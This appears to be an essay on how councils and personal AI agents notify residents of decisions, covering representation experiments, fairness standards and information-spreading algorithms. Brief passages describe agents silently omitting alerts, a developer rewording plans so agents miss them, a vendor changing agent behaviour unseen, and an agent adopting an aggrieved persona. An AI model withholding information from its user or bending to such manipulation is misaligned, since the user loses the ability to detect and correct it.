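Experiments can help show whether people would accept an agent speaking for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, sex, race and politics, and kept 746 after excluding those who failed an attention check. Participants divided a budget among four priorities on an AI policy topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government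 surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

Each participant tried three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, they debated the budget with four AI agents playing other people, while another AI drafted it.
- In representation by an agent, an AI interviewed them and then took their place in the debate.
- In the single-AI process, one model interviewed them and wrote the budget itself, using their answers and four invented interviews.

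On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They also judged both kinds of debate fairer than the single AI, with no clear difference between speaking for themselves and having an agent speak for them.

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The agents recovered just over half of the satisfaction gap on the ten-point scale, and about 40% on ratings given during the process. People liked being represented more than having one AI decide, but how much more depended on how they were asked.

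How accurately participants thought their agent had represented them explained almost none of their remaining preference for direct discussion. This fits the idea that people value taking part for its own sake. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". But some participants who spoke for themselves found it hard to keep up with the AI debaters.

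The experiment has several limits as evidence for personal agents. Participants never debated with other people, and when asked to imagine it, they were evenly split between doing so and using an agent. The budgets didn't affect anyone, and satisfaction doesn't show that an agent got its user a better result. The researchers chose the topics, so the agents never had to decide whether a topic was worth mentioning. Each agent also interviewed its user about the topic just before the debate, whereas an agent that followed every council meeting would usually have to rely on information it already had.

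### Would loyal agents for everyone be enough?

If personal agents worked well, it might seem unnecessary to worry about who hears from the council. The argument would run like this:

1. Everyone has a personal agent.
2. The agents are equally good.
3. Each agent knows what its user cares about.
4. The agents cause no new harm when they all act at once.
5. So everyone hears about the decisions that matter to them, and the council gets a fair picture of what people want.

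This argument is attractive because a personal agent removes the sender whose motives caused so much trouble. The nurse might happily tell her own agent that she works nights, although she wouldn't want the council to record it. The agent could then warn her about the delivery bay without revealing anything about her to anyone else. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents working for users could reduce the great power online platforms now have over those users.

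But all four premises have problems, which are worse for agents that speak for their users than for agents that only alert them.

### Unequal access and unequal agents

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having an agent available and being able to use it. An agent that costs nothing is still little help to someone who can't set it up or whose language it handles badly. Other people will refuse to use one on principle. Sharp and colleagues give no figures for who uses agents, but the invented town shows what effects unequal access could have.

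Suppose 60% of the nearby owners, 30% of the renters and 30% of everyone else have agents, and nobody without an agent hears about the flats. If the agents only send alerts and people respond at the usual rates, the council gets 108 replies, 40% of them in favour. Telling everyone would give 48%, which is much closer to the true figure of 57%. But if every agent writes to the council for its user and represents her accurately, the council gets 3,120 replies, 55% of them in favour.

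In this example, owners are only twice as likely as other people to have an agent, but up to 25 times as likely to respond to an alert. If agents wrote the letters themselves, only the difference in who has an agent would remain, so responses could become much more representative even if many people had no agent. Caputo's more modest agent would leave response bias in place.

A council might not give those letters the same weight as letters from people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), groups of three bargained over money, and players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human when both were in the group. The gap remained when the AI was labelled as acting for a person. It was nearly twice as large when humans were the majority, so the first people to use agents might be at a disadvantage. Bargaining over a few pounds is very different from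 reading letters about flats, but a councillor could easily be just as dismissive.

Even if everyone had an agent, some would have better ones. In December 2025, Anthropic tested this in a market where AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of its employees. In some versions of the market, the company randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Users of the weaker model didn't notice, and on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05.

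An agent's instructions, as well as its model, can affect how much influence it has in a debate. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates among agents representing simulated people and measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted. Agents had more influence when told to write at length or to be less cooperative. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. A pushy agent's advantage probably depends on the setting, but in a policy debate it would go to users who knew to ask for one.

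Rich users could also run more agents. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced groups could use large numbers of them to overwhelm public consultations, though they also expect cheap agents to help grassroots groups take part. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses, as remedies, giving everyone a basic agent and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second could work in a market, but all the comments on a planning application go to the same council.

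Differences in quality between agents matter much less when the agents only notify people than when they argue for them, as long as the cheap ones are good enough to find the important decisions. A nurse's cheap agent can still tell her about a pending decision on where to put a bin store, even if the landlord's agent is much better. But if the two agents argue about where it should go, the landlord's may win at her expense.

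### What the agent doesn't know

An agent that serves its user loyally can still be wrong about her. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied this on a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on what she thinks. At set intervals it looks through the open debates, joins those it thinks it knows enough about and writes an opinion on her behalf. The site had 159 agents and 140 debates when they wrote.

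Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. The average cosine similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 with notes and 0.649 with interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's default view was replacing the agent's information about its user.

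The comparison is weak because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views. But if the suspicion is right, the errors won't cancel out. Suppose 30% of the 3,120 agents in the invented town had too little information about their users and wrote their model's default opinion instead. If that opinion favoured the flats, support in the letters would rise from 55% to 69%. If those agents chose sides at random, it would be 54%.

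Users might also mislead their agents on purpose. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models people who choose strategically what to tell the AI that represents them. A resident who wants slightly less traffic might tell her agent that she wants none, hoping the group will settle in the middle. In Anthis and colleagues' simulated debates, giving exaggerated numbers gained more influence than giving none, but giving honest numbers gained even more.

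An agent's understanding of its user can also change over time. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that agents given repetitive, grinding tasks more often adopted the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, and an agent that watches agendas for years is also doing fairly repetitive work. In another experiment, small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals flipped an AI's voting recommendations. A developer could exploit this sensitivity to wording to keep a decision quiet, by running the most popular agents on drafts of his application until he found a description of the bin store that none of them flagged.

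### A missed alert leaves no trace

The nurse can tell her agent to stop if it bothers her about brick colours, but if it doesn't mention the bin store, she won't know to correct it and may think the council never told anyone. Sylvia could correct her avatar's view on Martian refugees only because she saw the suggestion.

This makes an agent that learns from its user's reactions send fewer and fewer alerts. It raises its threshold each time she dismisses an alert, but gets no feedback when it fails to send one it should have. Its record will seem to improve because she dismisses fewer alerts, even as it fails to tell her about more decisions that matter to her. Buterin's rule doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong, as the model in Nay's lobbying test often was.

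Users may rarely check their agents, even when there is something to see. Of 91 Habermolt users whose agents had posted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one, though the rest may have been satisfied. Once a week, the site emails users about the agent's action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Another language model picks that action by comparing what the agent did with the agent's notes, so it can't spot anything the notes leave out. The email also doesn't cover debates the agent decided to skip.

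An agent could instead show its user a random sample of the decisions it had kept from her. If it stays silent on 2,000 decisions a year, ten of which would have mattered to her, and she checks 50 at random, she has only about a 22% chance of finding any of the ten. It would be more efficient to show her decisions that nearly passed the threshold, or that a different company's agent would have flagged. A second agent built on the same model would probably miss the same things.

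Checking an agent takes work, though checking 50 short descriptions a year takes much less time than reading 2,000. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* says that using AI in governance probably just shifts people's effort from managing the activity to managing the bots, which seems too pessimistic for alerts. But the people with the least time to read agendas also have the least time to check an agent, so their agents' mistakes will last longest.

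The user may not be the only one who controls the agent. *Building Political Superintelligence* points out that the company behind the model can change how it behaves at any time. If a council were deciding whether to let that company build a data centre and the agent didn't mention it, the user couldn't tell whether the omission was deliberate or an honest mistake.

### When all the agents act at once

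Some evidence suggests that a town full of agents could work well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting in which artificial delegates learned how people voted and then replaced those who were absent. The results matched those under full turnout. This is encouraging for people who vote only sometimes, but a delegate has nothing to learn from if its user has never voted.

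Problems can arise even when every agent serves its own user perfectly. Suppose the plans for the flats contain a drainage fault that would cost each of 200 households £100. One resident could get it fixed by sending the council her photos of last winter's flood. Each agent estimates a 99% chance that someone else will write, so it values an alert to its own user at £1 and doesn't send it. If all 200 agents do this, nobody writes and the households lose £20,000 between them.

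The agents could avoid this by agreeing on whom to ask, though negotiation has its own problems. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which a group of agents with different goals were asked to govern themselves. They expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing. The opposite failure is also possible: if all 200 agents send a letter about the drains, the council learns nothing from the last 199 and has to sort through them, as it now does with AI-written objections.

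Popular agents could also gather a lot of power. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) considers *liquid democracy*, in which people can pass their votes to a delegate, who can pass them on again. It warns that one capable AI agent could end up with a great many users' votes. Separate personal agents would avoid this in theory, but if most of them ran on the same model, a single flaw could still change thousands of votes, and each user would see only her own vote.

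Even if every agent is perfectly loyal, the council may not hear from everyone fairly. Suppose it plans to move the bus stop up the hill, and agents for 300 drivers and three wheelchair users all write accurate letters. If the council counts the letters, the drivers win easily, although each might gain only a slightly quicker journey. Every agent has done its job, and none has any reason to point out that the three wheelchair users could lose their only way to work. A rule that protects small groups has to come from someone who can see all the responses.

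## Fair representation across groups

To stop 300 drivers from drowning out three wheelchair users, a council has to decide what balance would be fair. Several standards are plausible, and they conflict.

### Five standards for one bus stop

Suppose that moving the stop up the hill affects 1,000 people, and the council can afford to write to only 200 of them:

| Group | People | Stake each | Reply if told |
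|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 600 | 1 | 20% |
| Passengers who own their homes | 200 | 6 | 20% |
| Passengers who rent | 200 | 6 | 5% |

Few of the renters heard about the council's last few decisions. To keep things simple, nobody hears about this one without a letter. The council could reasonably adopt any of these standards:

- Equal chance: every affected person is equally likely to get a letter.
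- Equal notice among the equally affected: people with the same stake are equally likely to get one.
- Mirroring: the people who reply have the same mix of groups as the people affected.
- Proportion to stakes: someone with six times as much at stake is six times as likely to get a letter.
- Least informed first: letters go to the group that usually hears least, until everyone in it has one.

Four of these standards tell the council exactly how to divide its letters:

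| Standard | Letters to drivers / owners / renters | Average replies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance | 120 / 40 / 40 | 24 / 8 / 2 |
| Mirroring | 75 / 25 / 100 | 15 / 5 / 5 |
| Proportion to stakes | 40 / 80 / 80 | 8 / 16 / 4 |
| Least informed first | 0 / 0 / 200 | 0 / 0 / 10 |

Equal notice among the equally affected requires only that the council treat passengers alike whether they own or rent. An equal chance and notice in proportion to stakes both meet this standard. Mirroring fails it because a renter is four times as likely to get a letter as a homeowner who catches the same bus. No set of 200 letters can meet all five standards, since an equal chance requires sending 120 letters to drivers and proportion to stakes requires sending them 40.

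Giving everyone an equal chance of receiving a letter requires the least information about people and is the hardest method to abuse. But with 200 letters for 1,000 people, there is a 51% chance that none of the three wheelchair users gets one. Mirroring gives the council the most accurate picture of the people affected, but it treats residents partly as a means of getting that picture.

Most of the conflict disappears if the council can write to all 1,000. Everyone then has the same chance of a letter, and the least informed group no longer misses out. The council could allow for stakes by sending reminders to passengers. The replies would still not mirror the people affected, because renters would send only 10 of the 170 replies (6%) although they are 20% of those affected.

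### What people are owed when attention is scarce

These standards all assume the council owes each group some share of its letters. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues for a similar duty on online platforms in *The Algorithmic City*, a forthcoming book of lectures. Platforms decide how people can communicate and whose messages others are likely to see. He calls this a form of government, which has to be justified to the people it governs. Jørgensen (2023) agrees in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, and adds that platforms should meet standards for both how they govern and what they aim at.

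Lazar treats sharing scarce attention among moral equals as a matter of justice. Freedom of expression doesn't settle how to share it, because two platforms could allow exactly the same speech and still show their audiences very different speakers.

Lazar's theory of *communicative justice* adapts two ideas from the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that people with similar talent and ambition should have similar chances of getting a good job, and Lazar thinks speakers should have a similarly fair chance to reach an audience. Some people may still get more attention because of their talent or effort, but they should not get it because of their race or sex.

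Rawls also held that inequalities in wealth were fair only if they left the worst-off as well off as possible. For audiences, Lazar prefers a rule that platforms should make sure people in marginalised groups are not served worse because of their place in society. He applies the same principles to burdens. For example, a platform that leaves people to block their own abusers gives the work to the victims.

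Lazar writes mainly about social media, but his theory extends fairly naturally to notices. A notice makes its recipient an audience and perhaps later a speaker, so a renter who never gets one misses both the information and the chance to respond. A council that publishes everything on a website also leaves residents to search for what affects them, which is hardest for people with little spare time.

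The theory includes a shared benefit that Lazar calls *civic robustness*, the ability of people subject to some power to come together and hold it to account. To do this, they have to find one another, and it helps to know that others are paying attention too. Personal alerts don't help much with either. A nurse who gets an email about a delivery bay can't tell whether anyone else on her street got one, but anyone who sees a sign on the lamp post knows the neighbours can see it too.

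Some people would prefer platforms to stay neutral, for instance by showing posts in date order. Lazar accepts that this has an advantage, since nobody has to judge what others should see. But it leaves readers to do the filtering, and platforms make value judgements in the rest of their design anyway.

The worry about power is harder to answer. A company allowed to steer attention for the sake of justice could use that as an excuse to steer it towards its friends. Lazar argues that even an AI system that distributed attention perfectly would need the right to do so, and that users don't grant that right by accepting the terms of service. He would have elected governments set a broad mandate but stay out of daily operations, because the public needs to watch governments too. This separation is difficult for planning notices, because the council that issues them is the one residents need to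 watch.

The theory is also imprecise. In the bus stop case, it supports sending the renters extra letters, but the council couldn't use it to choose between sending 80, 100 or 200. Lazar defends his rule about marginalised groups only briefly, and he would weigh the interests of speakers against those of audiences without giving either priority.

Someone who doubts that platforms govern anybody could still accept a similar duty. Smith and Archer (2020) argue in *Epistemic Injustice and the Attention Economy* that it is an injustice to give people less attention than they are due as sources of knowledge. This lack of attention reduces their influence on what others believe and on which subjects seem worth discussing. The attention also has to be of the right kind. A disruptive pupil may take up most of a teacher's time without the teacher taking his ideas seriously, and a councillor could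 likewise count a renter's letter without reading it. But we would still need a separate argument for how much attention the renters are due.

### A guarantee for large groups

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, offers a more exact rule called *justified representation*, which Haris Aziz and colleagues defined in 2017 for electing committees. Suppose *n* users each approve some items on a list, and someone must select *k* of them. A group of users is *cohesive* if they all approve at least one item in common. The selection satisfies justified representation if every cohesive group of at least *n*/*k* users includes someone who approves at least one selected item.

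The threshold comes from dividing the places equally among the users. If 100 users have three places to fill, any third of them can claim one. In Janssens and Van De Putte's example, 45 users support the A proposals, 35 support the B proposals and 20 support the C proposals. A list of three would have to include at least one A proposal and one B proposal, but could leave out the C proposals.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, apply the rule to online comments. They give an example with six users, three red and three blue, and places for three comments. The platform scores each comment by *diverse approval*, which here means its approval rate in whichever group likes it less. With the simplest approvals that fit the example, the scores are:

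| Comment | Red users who approve | Blue users who approve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Rosa | Bill | 1/3 each |
| 4 | Ruth and Ray | Nobody | 0 |
| 5 | Nobody | Beth and Bob | 0 |

The platform picks comments 1, 2 and 3. Rosa and Bill like everything on the page, and the other four users like none of it. But *n*/*k* is 6/3, or 2, so Ruth and Ray are a large enough group to claim a place, and they agree on comment 4. Beth and Bob have the same claim to comment 5. The rule therefore requires the platform to pick comments 4 and 5, which leaves one place for comment 1, 2 or 3. All six users now like something on the page, but the total score falls from 1 to 1/3.

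Revel and colleagues define the *price* of justified representation as the best total score without the rule divided by the best total score with it. In this example the price is 3. They prove that the price cannot exceed *k* if comments that nobody approves score zero, so 3 is the worst case for three places. If the score depends only on a comment's wording, the price has no upper limit.

The rule lowers the total score much less when opinion divides into a few camps. Suppose there are γ camps, fewer than the *k* places, and each camp has a comment that all its members approve. The platform can satisfy the rule by selecting one such comment per camp, and then fill the other *k* − γ places with the highest scorers. The best total score without the rule is therefore at most *k*/(*k* − γ) times the best total score with it. With two camps and 20 places, that ratio is 20/18, or about 1.11.

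### The campus-protest experiment

Revel and colleagues tested the rule on ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. Americans had answered them in 2024 on Remesh, a tool that lets participants write their own answers and vote on other people's. Most of the questions had about 300 participants. The researchers selected eight answers to each question, so a cohesive group of about 40 people could claim one of the eight places.

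They scored the answers in three ways. Engagement was the number of people who approved an answer. Diverse approval was the lowest of the answer's three approval rates among left-, centre- and right-leaning participants. The third score used Google software that rates text for qualities such as respect, reasoning and compassion, so it is the closest to a measure of civility.

They then selected again with an algorithm that enforces justified representation. It looks at the people who don't yet approve of any selected answer and adds the answer that most of them approve. It repeats this until no answer has enough support among the people left over to meet the threshold, then fills the remaining places by score. The averages over the ten questions were:

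| Score | People who approved no selected answer, without the rule | With the rule | Score given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 5% |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| Text qualities | 5% | 2% | 10% |

(The last column comes from the results for each question. For text qualities, they imply an average price of about 1.12, although the paper's main text gives 1.18.)

Following the rule required little compromise because one or two answers were enough to satisfy it for every question. When the researchers ranked answers by engagement or diverse approval, the rule also improved coverage among left-, centre- and right-leaning participants, although the algorithm that enforced it didn't use their political leanings.

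For each of the ten questions, the eight answers with the highest text scores already satisfied justified representation, perhaps because respectful, well-reasoned answers appeal to many kinds of people. The algorithm doesn't check for this first, but a platform could have done so, kept those answers, and avoided the 10% loss in text qualities.

The result may instead be an artifact of how approval was estimated. Each participant voted on only a few answers, and Remesh's software estimated how likely they were to agree with the rest. Revel and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, and they suspect that the software may have overestimated approval of longer answers, which also tend to get higher text scores. They also only re-ranked old answers, and nobody saw the new selections, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have felt better represented.

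### From comments to alerts

Revel and colleagues ranked comments, so applying their rule to alerts is an inference. The rule fits best when many people get the same list, such as a monthly newsletter with room for 20 pending decisions. The decisions would be the items, and residents would "approve" the ones they wanted to hear about. In a town of 10,000 residents, *n*/*k* would be 10,000/20, or 500.

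Suppose 5,000 residents all want to hear about a school closure. This guarantee allows at most 499 of them to find nothing they want in the newsletter, because 500 such residents would be a cohesive group without representation. However, a single item could satisfy all 5,000, and the other 19 could go to other people's concerns. Stronger versions of the rule aim to give large groups more than one item.

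Smaller groups get no guarantee. The newsletter could leave out the planned flats even if all 400 nearby owners wanted to hear about them and nothing else. It would need 25 places to guarantee something to a group of 400, and 3,334 for a group of three wheelchair users. The guarantee depends on how many people are in a group, regardless of how much each of them has at stake.

Residents also can't approve a decision they don't know about, so someone would have to predict what people like the night nurse would want to be told about. A newsletter could satisfy the rule perfectly even if those predictions were bad.

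### Notices that people pass on

People also hear about decisions from friends and neighbours. Computer scientists who study *influence maximisation* try to choose a few people to tell first, called *seeds*, so that the news reaches as many people as possible. Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues (2019) studied who gets left out in *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks*. In their model, each person who hears the news has one chance to tell each contact, and succeeds with a fixed probability.

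Suppose the council can send one more letter. It could write to a club secretary, who would tell three people who otherwise wouldn't hear, or to a nurse who talks to nobody in the town. To reach the most people, it should write to the secretary. Fish and colleagues instead propose raising the chance of whoever is least likely to hear, as Rawls might. If everyone but the nurse already has some chance of hearing, the letter should go to her.

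This *worst-off objective* doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. Suppose Ann and Bob are in one group, and Cat and Dev are in another. Ann knows about the bus stop and has a 20% chance of telling Bob, who would then have a 20% chance of telling each of Cat and Dev. Cat and Dev therefore each have a 4% chance of hearing. Writing to Bob raises their chances to 20%, whereas writing to Cat leaves Dev at 4%. Writing to Bob is therefore best for the worst-off, and it also gives the highest average chance. But it widens the gap between the two groups' average chances from 56 percentage points to 80.

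Fish and colleagues prove a more modest result. If the lowest chance of being reached in the worse-off group can be raised, but not above the lowest chance the better-off group started with, the best choice under their objective will always raise it. Maximising the number of people reached does not guarantee this, and it can leave the worse-off group with nothing while the other gains.

The worst-off objective gives no help when too many people are isolated. If two people are completely cut off and the council has one letter, the lowest chance of hearing about the decision stays at zero whatever the council does, so the objective gives no reason to write to either of them.

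Finding the best seeds is NP-hard, and so is getting close to the best. Fish and colleagues therefore tried a shortcut that starts with the best-connected person and then repeatedly adds whoever seems least likely to hear. On six real networks of 803 to 8,638 people, it raised the lowest chance that any person had of hearing more than a standard method for maximising reach did. It also weakened the link between being well connected and hearing the news. The shortcut seemed to achieve higher average reach too on the three networks where they compared it, though it took roughly ten times as long to run.

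Later work has made it more practical to spread information fairly. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* (2024) introduces methods that reduce or avoid the slow step of estimating everyone's chance of receiving information, and tests them on more networks. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in Algorithms Used to Disseminate Information* (2024) measures fairness as the share of people who receive information more often and sooner than a benchmark model predicts. It reports that fairness can be greatly improved with little loss in total spread, and that some earlier methods designed to spread the benefits of information more equally did not close the gap.

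Giving groups equal numbers of letters may leave them unequally informed. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six people. The three in group A all know each other. In group B, two people know each other and the third knows nobody. Each person informed directly, called a seed, gains one unit of benefit and brings one unit to each contact.

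With one seed in each group, everyone in A gets a unit of benefit, but at most two people in B do, so the average benefit is 1 in A and at most 2/3 in B. Adding the isolated person in B as a seed makes the averages equal, but then two-thirds of B and only one-third of A get a letter. No choice of seeds makes both the letters and the benefits equal.

Even telling all six directly would fail, because people in A would hear the news more often and the model counts each repeat as an extra benefit. Counting repeats makes sense for encouragement, but much less for notice. If all that matters is whether a person has heard, telling everyone solves the problem.

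Du and colleagues also simulated a campaign on Pokec, a Slovak social network, with 1.6 million users, 1% of whom were seeds. They gave men and women almost equal shares of the seeds. Choosing the best-connected people of each sex left a gap of 0.1 units between men's and women's average benefits. Choosing different people, while keeping the numbers of men and women the same, almost eliminated the gap and kept 99% of the total benefit. A random selection of the same size kept only 12%.

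If owners talk to each other more than renters do, a council that writes to equal shares of both could therefore still leave renters less informed. But to use a method like this, the council would need a map of who knows whom, which few residents would want it to have. Du and colleagues modelled the benefits instead of observing them, and the results depend on how news spreads.

### When fairness and the user want different things

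So far the council has been deciding whom to tell without asking what each person wants to hear about. Suppose the nurse allows two alerts a month and would most like to hear about the bin store and a rent rule. If a library decision needs more renters' views, the system might use one of her alerts for that instead. A retired homeowner who enjoys planning might want every alert, but the system would withhold some because his side is already overrepresented.

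The case for serving the user is strongest when the alerts come from her own agent. She relies on it to act for her, and she might reasonably drop it if she found out it was using her to fill a quota. A seriously affected resident has a claim to be told, regardless of how often their neighbours respond. In the invented town, exact mirroring would mean telling only 2 of the 400 nearby owners about the flats.

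An agent that follows its user's past behaviour may keep her uninformed if she has never heard from the council. This also harms other people, because the council makes decisions for everyone based on the replies it gets. Lazar thinks a system that recommends posts should take into account what would be best for the community as well as what is most relevant to the user.

Withholding an alert is more serious than sending an extra one. An extra alert takes each reader little time. If 1,000 renters spend 30 seconds each on one, that is about eight hours in total, and at a 5% response rate the council gets 50 replies it would otherwise have missed. A withheld alert can deprive someone of the chance to object to a building next door. Withholding alerts also wouldn't silence the keenest commenters, who check the council's website anyway.

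Reweighting replies is usually a better way to stop one group from dominating than withholding notices, because it doesn't keep anyone from learning about the decision. A council therefore has good reason to send extra notices for fairness, but little reason to withhold any. A personal agent shouldn't do either without its user's consent, though it could let her opt in to occasional alerts on behalf of a group that is rarely heard.

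### Who draws up the groups

A council can make its notices look fair by choosing convenient groups, because figures for a group can hide who is missing within it. If it wrote to 20% of drivers and 20% of passengers, all 80 letters to passengers could go to homeowners. The choice of target matters just as much. In the Decide Madrid tests, the same methods looked fair or unfair depending on the mix of proposals the researchers aimed for.

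Justified representation is attractive partly because nobody has to draw up the groups, which emerge from what people approve. Revel and colleagues point out that a platform therefore doesn't need to know or guess anyone's race or religion. This approach also avoids meaningless combinations of categories, since a group counts only if its members agree on something. But the platform still needs to know what each person approves, and someone's views on campus protests may be as sensitive as their religion.

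Applying most other standards requires knowing who belongs to which group. To write first to wheelchair users, the council would need a list of them. If it relied on predictions instead, its letters could reveal guesses about people's health, much as letters about the debt advice centre would reveal guesses about their finances. People who hide a disability from their employer might prefer to miss the notice.

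A council can often reach a group without identifying its members. A sign at the bus stop, at a height that people in wheelchairs can read, would reach nearly everyone who catches the bus there. The council could also ask a disability group to pass on the notice, or let residents say which decisions they want to hear about.

To check whether it had missed a group, the council could ask a random sample of residents whether they had heard about the decision, and let them describe themselves anonymously. This is less precise than a database of everyone's circumstances, but the council would need such a database only to choose which individuals to tell, and many of its duties are to groups.

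### A public minimum with personal alerts on top

Based on these arguments, a two-part system seems reasonable. The council would have to give every affected group a minimum level of public notice, and personal alerts could add to that notice but not replace it. The council would be responsible for fairness between groups, and each agent could serve its user.

Nobody would read a letter about every decision, so the minimum has to be more selective. People with a lot at stake could get direct notice, however few they are. This would protect the three wheelchair users, whom a rule based on group size can't protect. For everyone else, the council could publish a short newsletter, alongside signs and a full public register. The newsletter's items could be chosen by justified representation, and it would cover large groups with smaller stakes. The wording should be the same for everyone, and the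 selection shouldn't depend on anyone's opinions or past replies.

At the bus stop, suppose the minimum reaches all 1,000 people, and half of the drivers and half of the homeowners also have agents whose reminders double their response rates. None of the renters has an agent. The average replies would be:

| Notice | Drivers / owners / renters replying | Renters' share |
|---|---|---|
| Personal alerts only | 120 / 40 / 0 | 0% |
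| Public minimum only | 120 / 40 / 10 | 6% |
| Both | 180 / 60 / 10 | 4% |

With personal alerts alone, the council hears from no renters. The minimum brings in replies from ten, but adding personal alerts reduces their share of replies from 6% to 4% because other people reply more. The design therefore ensures that some renters are heard, but not in proportion to their numbers. Having those ten replies at least allows the council to give them more weight.

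English planning already has roughly this structure, but the minimum can be little more than a sign on a lamp post that a nurse who gets home after dark may never read. If personal alerts improve, people with influence may stop noticing that public notices are poor, and the council will have less reason to improve them. A law could guard against this by requiring that a certain share of each affected group hear about a decision, rather than requiring a certain kind of sign.

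Agents could also keep people from seeing notices. If the nurse's agent sorts her inbox, it may file the council's official notice with the advertisements. By default, the agent could pass on any direct notice from a public body unchanged. The nurse should be able to switch this default off, just as she can throw away a letter, but the agent shouldn't make that choice for her.

A small council may not be able to afford direct notice for everyone with a serious stake. It would then have to ration its letters, and the five standards would conflict again. A lottery among people with similar stakes would at least treat them equally, and the council could add visits or phone calls for groups that its surveys show are missing out. To pay for these, it would have to decide how many fewer letters to send to the drivers.
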